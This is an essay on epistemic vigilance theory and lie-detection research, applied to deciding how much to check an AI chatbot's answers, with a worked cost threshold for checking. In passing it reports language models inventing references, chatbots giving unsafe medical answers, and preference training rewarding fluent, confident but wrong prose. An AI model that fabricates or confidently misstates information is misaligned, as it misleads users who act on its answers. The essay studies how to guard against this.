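# Epistemic vigilance and AI: how much to check what an AI system says

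## What epistemic vigilance theory says about when people check

People get most of what they know about history, medicine or their own neighbours from others, and some of what they hear is wrong, by mistake or on purpose. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argued that humans have a suite of mental and social mechanisms, together called epistemic vigilance, for guarding against this misinformation. The paper draws together philosophy, linguistics and psychology, reports no new experiments, and describes several of its own assumptions as rather speculative.

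The same problem comes up when the informant (whoever or whatever a claim comes from) is a machine. People ask AI systems whether a diet works or how to fit solar panels to a roof, two examples from *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026). The answers are useful but sometimes wrong. Kubsch cites a test in which a leading model drafted research proposals without grounding in the literature and invented 44.5% of the references, and an audit in which physicians judged 5 to 13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe. Checking every answer to avoid such errors would mean redoing the work that the AI was supposed to save, so users have to decide how much to check. The 2010 theory describes how people make that decision about one another.

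### Why listening is risky

For Sperber and colleagues, other people's interests are a bigger problem than their competence. If competence were the only worry, blind trust would be a decent policy, because other people are wrong about as often as the listener is and know things the listener doesn't. But while a listener wants something true and relevant, a speaker wants to produce an effect in the listener and does best by saying whatever produces it, true or false. Often the truth will do, and it is usually easier to manage than a lie. Parents who teach their own children have no reason to mislead them, but people also talk to many others whose interests only partly overlap with theirs.

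The evolutionary argument is that communication lasts only if receivers gain more than they lose, on average, by paying attention, because otherwise they would stop. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of the seven authors, gave two examples in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Some gazelles jump on the spot in front of the wild dogs that hunt them. A sick or old gazelle can't do it, so the jump is a reliable sign of fitness, and the dogs can act on it even though predator and prey want opposite things. A foetus has no comparably reliable way to show how much nourishment it needs, so mother and foetus both produce vast amounts of hormones as they compete for resources, without conveying any information.

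According to epistemic vigilance theory, vigilance keeps listening to others worthwhile for humans. Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony*, credits speakers' honesty more than hearers' vigilance. Sperber replied in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that this honesty is itself largely a result of vigilance. Researchers still dispute how effective human vigilance is.

### Trusting and watching at the same time

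According to the theory, vigilant people can still trust others, though not blindly. Sperber and colleagues compare conversation to walking down a crowded street. Walkers trust the strangers around them not to collide with them. They also keep track of where everybody is heading, mostly without being aware of it, and pay closer attention when someone is absent-minded or aggressive. Their trust is reasonable because they and the people around them are all watching where others are going.

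Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues in the early 1990s supported a competing view. Participants read statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. On some trials, a second task distracted them just as the signal came. They later tended to remember false statements from those trials as true, and made the opposite mistake less often. Gilbert concluded that people accept what they hear at first and need spare attention to reject it afterwards.

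The weak point of these experiments is that an ordinary participant can't infer anything from learning that a Monishna is not a star. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran similar experiments in 2005 with statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Mercier makes the same point in his Reason magazine article *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, and adds that people's first reaction to "soft soap is edible" is to reject it.

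People who examine a claim only when the circumstances call for it must still be on the lookout for those circumstances, which is already a form of vigilance. Sperber and colleagues therefore suggest that a remark may start two processes in parallel, one that works out what the speaker means and one that assesses whether to believe it.

Mazzarella and Vaccargiu (2024), in *Communication*, contrast Sperber's model with one from the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Mikhail Kissine, in which being told where Johnny is produces a belief as directly as seeing him there, and people filter what they hear only under special conditions. Mazzarella and Vaccargiu argue against this direct transfer of belief, citing research on how small children extend and withhold trust. The models give different explanations for why someone isn't checking: on Millikan's, nothing has prompted them to, while on Sperber's,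 they have normally begun some assessment and either found nothing wrong or run out of attention.

### From understanding a claim to believing it

Hearers can assess a claim because they can understand it without accepting it. A speaker aims to inform the hearer of something and to get the hearer to recognise that aim. The second aim can succeed even if the first fails, because the hearer can recognise what the speaker wants them to believe and still not believe it.

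In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Barbara has asked Joan to bring a bottle of champagne to a dinner party. Andy objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara answers, "Joan has money." Andy had assumed that Joan was an underpaid junior academic. He takes Barbara to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, because that would be worth hearing if it were true. If he interpreted Barbara so as to agree with her as far as possible, he would take her to mean only that Joan has some money, as most people do, and her answer would be pointless. To understand her as he does, Andy has to tentatively treat the claim as though he were going to accept it, which the theory calls a "stance of trust". He then knows what Barbara means, but may still think that she is wrong about Joan.

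Whether he then believes Barbara depends partly on how reliable he thinks she is. Source vigilance is this assessment of the informant. A reliable informant is both competent, meaning that they have true information on the topic, and benevolent, meaning that they intend to share it truthfully with this audience. A speaker who doesn't care whether a statement is true is not benevolent in this sense, and neither is a liar.

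Both conditions vary with the topic, the audience and the occasion. Joan may be a good guide to Japanese prints but a worse one when she is trying to sell you a print. Tracking all this takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of the person, which they form very quickly. Willis and Todorov (2006) showed participants photographs of faces for a tenth of a second. Their judgements of trustworthiness correlated at 0.73 with those that other participants made with no time limit, slightly more closely than judgements of attractiveness did (0.69). The study did not test whether these impressions were accurate. Even trained observers have trouble detecting lies from a speaker's manner, including when the speaker is a three-year-old child.

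Content vigilance is the assessment of the claim itself, whoever makes it. A few claims, such as a valid proof or the words "I am mute" spoken aloud, can be accepted or rejected without further evidence. Most have to be compared with what the hearer already believes, but no one can review everything they know each time somebody speaks. According to the theory, understanding a remark already involves recalling a few related beliefs and drawing inferences from them. If the remark contradicts those beliefs, the hearer tends to notice the contradiction in the process. This coherence check takes almost no extra effort, but it can miss an error if the hearer didn't recall the belief that would expose it.

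When a claim clashes with a belief, three things can happen, depending on how much the hearer trusts the source and how firmly they hold the belief.

1. The hearer rejects the claim. A drunk in the street announces that there is a white elephant around the corner, and the hearer walks on.
2. The hearer corrects the belief. Gil looks as if he is in his early twenties, but he says that he is 29. He ought to know, and a guess from someone's face is easy to give up.
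3. The hearer has to decide which to revise. Lucy, whom the hearer trusts, says that Gil must be in his early thirties, and the hearer had been fairly sure that he was ten years younger. Either the estimate or the confidence in Lucy has to give way.

Settling the case of Lucy usually takes conscious thought about one's own beliefs. A claim can also clash with a belief indirectly. Somebody who thinks Gil is a doctor and then hears that he is 22 finds no contradiction until they remember how long medical training takes. When the conflicting information comes from perception, the question of whom to trust doesn't arise. A person who believes Joan is in the garden and then hears her voice in the living room just changes their belief.

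### How arguments get past a doubtful hearer

A speaker who expects a hearer to resist can also give reasons. For example, Andy remarks that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks he does, but Andy probably won't take her word for it, so she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed the visits himself, or he may accept that much from Barbara. Given the visits and what he knows about why people travel, a girlfriend in New York looks likely. Barbara has widened the narrow set of beliefs against which he was checking her claim. If the argument is good, he can't consistently accept the premises and reject the conclusion.

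The philosopher Paul Grice noticed that in a case like this the listener is supposed to be convinced by the premises rather than by trust in the speaker. Sperber and colleagues go further and argue that the main function of reasoning is to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate the arguments others make. They count people's well-known bias towards their own side as evidence, since a mechanism for persuading others ought to find reasons in the speaker's favour. The bias does limited damage as long as the listener is on the other side and examines those reasons critically. Among people who already agree, it can make everyone more extreme.

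Mercier told 80,000 Hours that in laboratory studies, people quite easily give up even strongly held wrong answers to small logical or mathematical problems once someone shows them a good argument, which they can follow. Sperber pointed out, in a lecture summarised in PERITIA's *Watch Dan Sperber on Trust versus Argument*, that when experts speak, the audience often cannot properly assess the argument. Such an argument can still impress or intimidate people without giving them a reason they can evaluate.

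### Evidence-gating and its two readings

This logic could be called "evidence-gating", though the term is not Sperber and colleagues' own. A hearer accepts, doubts or rejects a claim according to the evidence about its source, its content and the arguments for it. The term leaves open what the hearer does without evidence either way. They might accept the claim only once they have positive evidence, such as a good track record or a sound argument (a strict reading), or accept it unless they find a reason to doubt it (a permissive one).

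Sperber and colleagues (2010) lean towards the permissive reading but don't fully commit to it. Their central statement is that the tentative trust involved in comprehension leads to acceptance only if vigilance "does not come up with reasons to doubt". Strictly, this means that a claim which raises doubts won't be accepted, and it leaves open whether a claim which raises none will be. But they name no other condition in that passage. They also allow that a bias towards accepting what people say wouldn't be irrational, since most communication is presumably honest. However, they deny that interpreting a claim as if one were going to accept it amounts to accepting it, even "by default", and they think that philosophers who treat trust as the default are wrong.

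The strict reading is clearer in later work. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, including Mercier, 2018) proposes that people evolved to give what others tell them less weight than their own view, unless a sign of expertise or a strong argument supports it. Mercier's article for Reason makes much the same point. Other researchers have adopted this version of the theory. *Emotions in misinformation studies* describes people as sceptical by default and open only to information that passes several checks of trustworthiness.

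The evidence behind the strict reading comes from studies of advice. People typically move only 20 to 30% of the way from their own estimate towards somebody else's. Trouche and colleagues tested whether this is because people can recall the reasons for their own answer but not for the other person's. In their first experiment, 99 participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries. They then saw another participant's estimate for each country next to a reminder of their own, and could revise. For one country, the "reminder" was an arbitrary number and the "other person's" estimate was the participant's own original answer. Only 23% said afterwards that they had noticed. The others favoured the number they thought was theirs over their real answer, so their preference can't have come from their reasons for the real one.

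Everyone in that study had an answer, or believed they had, before the advice arrived. Trouche and colleagues cite work by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel in which people saw others' opinions before they could form their own, and then weighed those opinions with little of the usual bias. Mercier, too, writes mainly about messages that don't fit what people already think. The two readings may therefore describe different situations. People may be strict with claims that contradict their views and much more permissive when they have no view to defend. Someone who asks an AI system a question because they don't know the answer often has no view to defend.

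Philosophers have debated a parallel pair of positions about when a belief is justified, rather than how minds work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls them Positive Reasons and Presumptive Right. Under Positive Reasons, a hearer is justified in believing a speaker if and only if the hearer has positive reasons, not ultimately based on testimony, to think the testimony is reliable, and has no undefeated evidence that it is false or unlikely to be true. Presumptive Right requires only that the hearer have no such evidence.

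Two cases show how the views differ. In one, a reader comes across a claim by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. In the other, from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, someone sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which records that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. Neither person has any reason to doubt or believe what they read. Presumptive Right still entitles them to believe it, which critics of that view think is obviously wrong. Positive Reasons also faces awkward cases. A traveller in a strange country who asks a passer-by the way to the hotel seems entitled to believe the answer. Three-year-olds learn from their parents well before they could have confirmed that their parents are reliable.

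Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson defend a version of Presumptive Right on which the hearer must also be on the lookout for signs of trouble, much like Sperber and colleagues' walker in the crowd. This permissive policy depends on errors showing some sign that something is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 answers in 100 are wrong, that 8 of those 10 give some warning, and that right answers never do. A person who accepts every answer without a warning accepts 92, of which 2 are wrong, or about 2%. If only 1 of the 10 wrong answers gives a warning, the same person accepts 99, of which 9 are wrong. Being just as watchful has then reduced the error rate only from 10% to about 9%. The permissive reading lets a hearer accept a source that shows no signs of trouble, whether or not it is reliable, while the strict reading requires some evidence in its favour first.

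### When people should check more

"Checking" can mean the quick assessment people make as they understand a message, or it can mean following up a citation or asking someone who knows. According to Kubsch, the quick assessment happens with every message and gives a rough sense of how much scrutiny the message deserves. People do the more effortful kind of checking only when that passes a threshold. Where the threshold should be depends on how much harm errors do and how much effort checking takes. According to the theory, four things should increase checking.

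- The stakes or the relevance are high. Vigilance takes effort, and hardly anyone spends it on a radio report about a sport they don't follow. Sperber and colleagues write mostly about relevance. Stakes are a natural extension, since a claim that someone is about to act on matters to them if it is false.
- The source has been wrong before. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate, and by the age of four children expect an incompetent informant to be less reliable. Vervet and rhesus monkeys stop responding to an individual that has given a series of false alarm calls, although they may simply be treating its calls as noise.
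- The informant's interests diverge from the hearer's. Joan selling a print is the standard case. Four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will tell them something false, even though such informants usually present themselves as well-meaning.
- The content clashes with what the hearer believes. According to *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, the more a message conflicts with people's existing beliefs, the likelier they are to reject it, though a good argument can overcome the resistance.

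The theory predicts when people will check more or less, but it doesn't quantify the difference. It also implies that people will check least when the matter seems minor, the source has no known errors, nobody appears to gain from misleading them and the claim fits what they already think, though a claim that meets all these conditions can still be wrong.

The theory was made for human informants, who have beliefs and interests of their own. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, produces its answers differently. Its developers first train it to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and training on an enormous body of writing repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next one more probable. At this stage the model learns which words tend to follow which. The blog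 post *Honest Non-Signals* (2026) argues that when a user accuses a chatbot of doing something wrong and it apologises, the apology is weak evidence about what it did, because apologies usually follow such accusations in the training text. Next, people compare or rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Kubsch argues that this favours fluent and confident prose, which readers like, even where the content is wrong. Developers also train models on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass a set of tests. The reward then depends on the result rather than on whether a reader finds the answer convincing, so this training pushes directly towards correct answers, as far as the automatic check is a good one.

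## How well vigilance works between people

A listener can watch carefully for deception and still miss it. Michaelian calls this watching "bare vigilance" and calls it "effective vigilance" only when it often succeeds. The evolutionary argument for the theory depends on effective vigilance, because listeners gain nothing from watching for lies that they then believe. Michaelian argues that much of the evidence Sperber and colleagues cite shows only bare vigilance.

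### Believing first and doubting later

Gilbert's experiments with invented Hopi words seemed to show that people don't check what they're told at first. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, explain the idea with a library. The librarian could put a red tag on every work of fiction and a blue tag on everything else, or could tag only the fiction. Tagging only the fiction saves work, but a new novel that the librarian hasn't read yet looks just like non-fiction. Descartes thought that people hold an idea neutrally until they have judged it, as in the library with two tags. Spinoza thought that people accept every idea as true when they understand it and afterwards tag the ones they reject, as in the library that tags only fiction. Both systems work equally well given enough time, so an experimenter has to interrupt people before they finish judging an idea to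 find out which system they use.

In the experiment, 35 students read 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", and after most of them the word "true" or "false" appeared. Sometimes a tone interrupted the student three-quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button. In a later test, the students correctly identified 55% of the true statements and 55% of the false ones when no tone had sounded. After a tone, they did about as well on true statements (58%) but much worse on false ones (35%).

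People who guess "true" whenever they are unsure would produce the same pattern. To check for this, Gilbert and colleagues included statements that the students had never seen, and the students wrongly called these false more often than true (8% against 3%). Still, each student saw only two false statements with a tone, so the 35% is based on only about 70 answers.

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) found no automatic acceptance when people could infer something from a statement being false. *You don't have to believe everything you read* (Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann, 2008) examined the role of prior knowledge. It repeated Gilbert's procedure with 36 psychology students, using statements about real things. People like the participants had firm views on some of the statements ("Perfume contains scents", "Soft soap is edible") and were unsure about others ("Krypton is a noble gas", "Toothpaste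 contains sulphur"). The tone reduced correct answers from 55% to 45% for false statements on unfamiliar matters, but only from 83% to 79%, which was not a statistically significant drop, for false statements that contradicted firm knowledge. In another experiment, participants only had to judge whether a word was spelt correctly, yet they had more trouble answering "yes" when the word belonged to a false sentence, so they had evidently assessed the sentence without being asked to.

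Even on unfamiliar matters, the bias towards belief may come from guessing. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, showed claims about invented brands to 208 people. Most claims carried a green badge for "true" or a red one for "false". If Spinoza were right, people would store only the fact that a claim was false, so they would remember the red badges better. A statistical model that separated remembering from guessing showed no such advantage. When most claims were true, participants remembered 62% of the "true" badges and 66% of the "false" ones. When most were false, the figures were 61% and 57%. Neither gap was significant. The study did not distract anyone, though, so it tests Spinoza's idea about storage more directly than Gilbert's finding about interruption.

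Other results on the bias towards "true" are mixed. Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025), in *Processing of veracity cues*, cite work by Street and Kingstone in which the bias appeared only when participants couldn't answer "unsure", and work by Pantazi and colleagues in which it appeared without distraction. Brian Bergstrom's 2012 dissertation used Gilbert's method and found no sign of the bias when the statements were about avoiding danger.

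Suspicion can also start automatically. Richter and colleagues describe an experiment by Schul, Mayo and Burnstein in which participants saw a face they had learned to associate with false messages. Words then helped them recognise opposites more than synonyms. For example, "hollow" helped them recognise "full" more than "transient" helped them recognise "temporary". The review *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way* argues from such findings that people can spontaneously reject information as well as accept it.

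Together, these experiments make it unlikely that people believe everything they understand. People quickly reject a falsehood if they know something that contradicts it or already distrust its source. Otherwise, they have little reason to reject it, however alert they are.

### What children do with a bad informant

Distrust of a source has to come from somewhere. Researchers have studied its beginnings in young children, usually with puppets as the informants.

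*The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) reports three studies with children aged roughly three to five. In the first, an adult described one puppet as kind and another as mean, and even three-year-olds preferred what the kind one told them. In the second, the adult said that a puppet was a big liar who always told lies. Three-year-olds tended to believe it anyway, while children of four and over worked out that the opposite of what it said was true. In the third, the children heard only that the puppet was mean and didn't want them to find a sweet, so they had to infer that it would mislead them about the hiding place. Children began to manage this at about four and improved over the next two years.

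Clément, Koenig and Harris (2004) tested how children respond to a speaker's competence. They told children aged three, four and five that one puppet always gave the right answer and another gave strange answers, then let them watch the puppets do so. The four- and five-year-olds, but not clearly the three-year-olds, tended to prefer the reliable puppet. They also believed what they had seen themselves over what the reliable puppet said when the two conflicted.

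Michaelian objects that in all these experiments somebody told or showed the children who was unreliable. The studies establish that children use such information once they have it, and roughly when they learn to, but not that they can pick out a liar they know nothing about. People are in that position with most speakers. Clément had pointed out in 2010 that children also consider an informant's age, how familiar the informant is and whether others agree. Michaelian replies that adults also rely on signs they associate with lying, and that this helps them very little. Like adults, children seem to mistakenly take a speaker who looks away to be lying.

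### Catching a liar in the act

Michaelian's main evidence comes from research on lie detection. In a typical experiment, people watch videos of strangers and judge whether each one is lying or telling the truth. The psychologist Aldert Vrij reviewed these studies in 2008 and found an average accuracy of about 54%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing at random.

One reason is that people look for the wrong signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of respondents said that liars look away. Of the 46 studies of this that Vrij reviewed, five found that liars looked away more than truth-tellers, six found that they did so less, and 35 found no difference. Hesitations and pauses are no better as signs of lying. There are a few real differences, such as a change in vocal pitch, and lies tend to be shorter and less plausible than true statements, but the effects are mostly small.

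Critics have replied that judging strangers on video is an unfair test of how well people detect lies. Evolutionary theorists William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argued that people would do better with somebody they know, but Michaelian answers that studies of close relationships contradict this. According to Shieber's *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, detection rates are also low across different settings, whether the liar's motive is strong or weak, and customs officials and police officers do badly too.

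The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains the 54% differently, and Michaelian adopts his explanation. Suppose a class averages 55 out of 100 on a true-or-false exam, and hardly anyone scores much above or below that. Perhaps every student knows a tenth of the material and guesses the rest. Or perhaps ten questions are so easy that everybody gets them right, and the other ninety are so hard that everybody guesses. Levine thinks lie detection resembles the second exam. A few liars give themselves away to almost anyone, and the rest lie without showing it. This would explain why training and experience barely improve people's scores, and why speakers vary much more in how honest they seem than hearers vary in their skill at detecting lies.

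Participants in these experiments also tend to judge that people are telling the truth. Levine has since built a general account on this finding, called truth-default theory. According to this theory, people ordinarily believe one another without considering the possibility of a lie, and become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie or a contradiction with known facts. Sperber and colleagues had asked how anyone could notice such prompts without already being vigilant. Michaelian answers that the attention needed to follow a conversation is enough to notice that a speaker has suddenly become very nervous.

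Believing by default works well if lies are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a hearer correctly judges 61% of true statements and 47% of lies, which averages out at 54% when half the statements are lies. If only 10 statements in 100 are lies, the hearer believes about 60 of the 100, and about 5 of those are lies. The share of lies among the statements believed is then about 9% instead of 10%, but the hearer has also rejected about 35 true statements. Someone who believed everything would have been right 90 times out of 100.

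Michaelian goes too far in suggesting that deliberate vigilance is highly reliable once something has triggered it. Participants in lie-detection experiments judge deliberately, because the researchers have asked them to, and they are still right only 54% of the time. Deliberate attention probably works well only on transparent liars.

The experiments also leave out most of what epistemic vigilance covers. Participants usually can't look anything up, ask a third person or wait to see what happens, and they often have no knowledge to check the story against. Sperber and colleagues conceded in 2010 that people are bad at detecting lies from behaviour, and asked for research on how people adjust their trust to the speaker, topic and situation. The 54% figure is therefore strong evidence against trusting our sense of who looks honest, but weaker evidence about how well people detect lies when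 they can check the facts.

People judge competence poorly from appearances too. Shieber cites a 2009 study by Antonakis and Dalgas in which adults and children saw photographs of politicians they didn't know. Their judgements of who looked more competent predicted election results more than 70% of the time, although faces don't reveal intelligence. Shieber concludes that people are vigilant, but mainly about social status rather than truth. That is a lot to infer from photographs and elections, because a voter who knows little about the candidates may rely on their faces but still choose a plumber by whether the last repair held.

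### Why speakers are mostly honest

If hearers catch so few lies as they are told, something else must explain why listening to people is usually worthwhile. Michaelian's explanation is that people seldom lie. Studies that have tried to count lies in daily life suggest that most people lie rarely and a few lie often, although Michaelian admits that this evidence is too limited to be conclusive.

He gives three reasons for this honesty. A liar who is found out loses credibility with others. Most people have learned to feel bad about lying. Lying also takes more mental effort, because a liar has to suppress the truth, invent a consistent story, and watch both their own behaviour and the listener's reaction. Experiments by Vrij's group support this last point, since lies become easier to detect when the liar has to do another demanding task at the same time.

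Sperber replied in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* that this honesty is largely an effect of vigilance. Both sides can agree that lies are rare and hard to spot. But Sperber's view implies that people would lie more if hearers stopped checking, because lying would then be safe, while Michaelian's implies that guilt and the effort of lying would keep most people honest.

Nobody can run that experiment on a whole society, but we can ask whether each of Michaelian's three reasons would survive it. Loss of credibility would not, because it requires somebody to discover the lie, remember who told it and treat that person differently. Michaelian says that people often discover lies later, from physical evidence or from somebody else, but he doesn't count this as vigilance because he uses the word only for detection on the spot. Sperber and colleagues also use it for social mechanisms,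 so by their definition his point supports their view.

The effort of lying also depends partly on the listener. A liar who knew that nobody would check could tell an incoherent story and wouldn't need to watch anyone's reaction. Suppressing the truth would still take some effort, so Michaelian keeps part of this reason. Guilt is the reason that could best survive without vigilance, at least for a while, since people can feel it even when no one will find out.

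Some evidence also poses a problem for Sperber. Listeners can't easily check much of what they hear, and they often forget who told them something. If fear of discovery were the main thing keeping people honest, they should lie freely in those cases. Researchers could settle the matter only by comparing how often people lie when listeners can and can't check, and the studies Michaelian cites for low rates of lying don't include that comparison.

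Current evidence suggests that people are poor at spotting a lie while someone is telling it. Vigilance works better afterwards, when facts come out and liars' reputations suffer, and the prospect of being caught probably discourages some lies. Researchers still disagree about how much honesty would remain without vigilance.

Both authors also treat competence as the smaller problem. Michaelian argues on evolutionary grounds that people's perceptions and inferences must be fairly reliable, because false beliefs generally harm the person who holds them. Someone who means to tell the truth will therefore usually succeed.

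### Why mass persuasion usually fails

In his book *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier defends human vigilance with evidence from mass persuasion. If people were gullible, those with money, authority and an audience should be able to make them believe almost anything. He argues that politicians, advertisers and religious leaders find this very hard to do, and that their attempts almost never change public opinion much.

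He told 80,000 Hours that he now prefers the name "open vigilance". It seems to him that humans started out suspicious and became more open, the reverse of the usual story of an arms race in which gullible ancestors gradually learned to be suspicious. Chimpanzees usually ignore a person who points to where something is, because they live among others they have little reason to trust. If the common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans was similar, humans started out closed to what others could tell them, and vigilance allowed them to accept more of it.

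Mercier thinks the main problem with how people handle information today is that they reject correct information, and that this is a bigger problem than gullibility. Those who refuse vaccines or think that an election was stolen have nearly all heard the correct account and rejected it. He also doubts that people hold many of their strange beliefs the way they hold ordinary ones. People who say that the CIA organised the 11 September attacks, which would make it murderous and all-powerful, still post about it under their own names, whereas an employee who sees the boss shredding documents tends to keep quiet out of fear.

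Failed propaganda shows that people are hard to persuade, but not that they can tell good information from bad, because a person who ignored every message would resist propaganda just as well. People also reject good information, such as sound advice about vaccines, as Mercier's own examples show. To show discernment, researchers need cases in which the same people accept what is right and reject what is wrong. Mercier's laboratory studies come closer to this by showing that good arguments persuade people to give up wrong answers to logical problems, but the studies only cover problems whose solutions the participants can follow.

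Mercier's evidence also comes mostly from messages such as advertisements and political speeches, which reach people who didn't ask for them, often contradict what those people think, and give them no chance to reply. He says that being stubborn makes sense in that situation, and that people are much more willing to change their minds when talking with friends, family and colleagues. Someone who asks an informant a question has requested the message, can ask follow-up questions and may not have an opinion yet, so public resistance to propaganda is a poor guide to how that person will treat the answer.

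### What a new informant changes

Those who think that hearers filter well still have to ask whether the same filters work on an AI system. The experiments suggest that they might when the user already knows the subject. An engineer who asks for a summary of familiar material will tend to notice a false sentence without trying, like the participants who read that soft soap is edible. The same engineer asking about a rare disease is less likely to notice one, like the students who read about krypton.

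Warnings about the source may help less with AI than they did with the puppets. A four-year-old who knows that a puppet always lies can simply believe the opposite of what it says, but no such rule works for an informant that is usually right. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes applies equally to all of its answers, so it doesn't help users tell which ones are wrong. Users also can't count on the signs of nerves that give away a transparent liar, because a language model can produce a false sentence in the same tone as a true one.

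Those who think that communication is reliable mainly because speakers are honest need to explain what would make an AI system honest. The reasons people are honest don't automatically apply to it. A language model uses about as much computation to produce a false sentence as a true one of the same length, and there is no good reason to assume that it feels guilt. Its developer can lose customers over errors, but only if somebody discovers them. An AI system's honesty therefore has to come from its training and from the people who build, sell and inspect it.

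Competence is also a bigger problem with AI than it was for Sperber and Michaelian. Sperber and colleagues reasoned that other people are wrong about as often as the listener is, but nothing guarantees that of a machine. Michaelian's evolutionary reason doesn't apply either, because a model isn't harmed when it gives the wrong dose of a medicine. It can be wrong with no intention to mislead anybody, and much more often on some topics than on others. Believing by default worked in the example above because 90 statements in 100 were true. The user of an AI system has to ask how many of its statements are true for the kind of question at hand.

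## Deciding how much checking an answer deserves

A user who knows that an AI system gets 1 in 20 answers of some kind wrong still has to decide whether to check the next one. Sperber and colleagues considered a similar question, whether people gain anything by being vigilant about each other's competence. They answered that it depends on the "cost and reliability" of the vigilance, but did not elaborate. Their answer is easy to turn into a rule like the one doctors have long had for deciding when to test a patient.

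### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that somebody filling in a tax return asks a chatbot whether they can claim a certain deduction, and it answers yes. They can claim it straight away or look at the tax office's website first. Six quantities matter:

- p, the probability that the answer is wrong
- L, the loss from acting on a wrong answer
- d, the probability that the check catches an error if there is one
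- c, the cost of the check
- a, the probability that the check wrongly condemns a right answer
- F, the cost of giving up a right answer

A person who accepts the answer loses pL on average. A person who checks it pays c for certain. They still lose L if the answer is wrong and the check misses the error, which has probability p(1 − d), and they lose F if the answer is right and the check condemns it, which has probability (1 − p)a. Checking is therefore better when

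c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)aF < pL,

which simplifies to

pdL > c + (1 − p)aF.

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents, and the right side is the price of the check plus the average cost of its false alarms. Solving for p gives the checking threshold, the probability of error above which the check is worth its cost:

p > (c + aF) / (dL + aF).

Suppose, in an invented example, that wrongly claiming the deduction leads to 400 minutes of letters and penalties, and that the check takes 4 minutes, catches 80% of errors and never marks a right answer as wrong. The threshold is 4/(0.8 × 400), or 1.25%, so the person should check unless fewer than 1 in 80 such answers are wrong. If they had asked whether a nearby shop was open, and a wrong answer would waste 10 minutes, the threshold for the same check would be 4/(0.8 × 10), or 50%.

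Now suppose that people misread the tax office's page 5% of the time and give up a deduction they were entitled to, worth 100 minutes of their wages. The threshold for the tax question rises to 9/325, or about 2.8%. False alarms matter most when errors are rare. If 20 answers in 1,000 are wrong, this check catches 16 of them but also flags 49 correct ones, so three-quarters of its alarms are false. *HALLMARK* (2026), an evaluation of tools that look for faulty citations, similarly concludes that checkers built on language models are worth using mainly where errors are common or where a person reviews the alarms afterwards.

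The rule also assumes that catching an error avoids the whole loss. Often the user then has to redo the task alone and may get it wrong too. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) accounts for this by multiplying the loss by the worker's chance of success and subtracting the effort of redoing the task. If redoing it takes 40 minutes and succeeds three times in four, a loss of 400 counts as 260, and the threshold rises from 1.25% to 1.9%.

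A user can often choose between a quick check and a thorough one. Calling an accountant might take 10 minutes longer than reading the website and catch 95% of errors instead of 80%. If a missed error would lose the user the equivalent of 400 minutes, the call is worth the extra time only when the chance of error is above about 17%. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar comparison for automated checks, weighing the extra resources each better check uses against the extra errors it catches. When there are enough grades of check to choose from, the amount of checking rises fairly smoothly with the chance of error. That fits Kubsch's definition of calibrated vigilance as "scrutiny in proportion to how unreliable a claim is likely to be".

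A user can also use the result of an easy check to decide whether to make a more demanding one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows that the best policy has two cut-offs. The user accepts answers that score above the upper cut-off on the easy check, rejects those that score below the lower one, and makes the more demanding check only for those in between.

### When to drop an answer without checking it

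The person with the tax return could also leave the deduction out, which costs them F if the answer was right, or (1 − p)F on average. If they had no way to check, they should claim the deduction only when p is below F/(F + L), which is 20% with the figures above. If they can check, then allowing for the check's false alarms, they should claim without checking when p is below 2.8%, check when it is between 2.8% and 52%, and leave the deduction out without checking when it is above 52%. At that level of doubt, claiming would be too risky even if the answer passed the check, or so close to too risky that the check wouldn't be worth four minutes.

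The physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived a pair of thresholds like this for medical tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) applied their method to patients with fever in Burkina Faso in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* In the rainy season, a child under five had a 63% chance of having malaria. The disease is so dangerous to small children, and the treatment so safe, that a nurse should treat any child whose chance is above 3.2%, even without a test. A negative result wouldn't change that decision, so testing was pointless. For older patients in the dry season the chance was 1.7%, just too low to justify either a test or treatment. For older patients in the rainy season it was 25%, which fell between their two thresholds of 3% and 61%. The test was worth doing for them when the researchers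 ignored the cost of the test and the drugs, but not when they included it.

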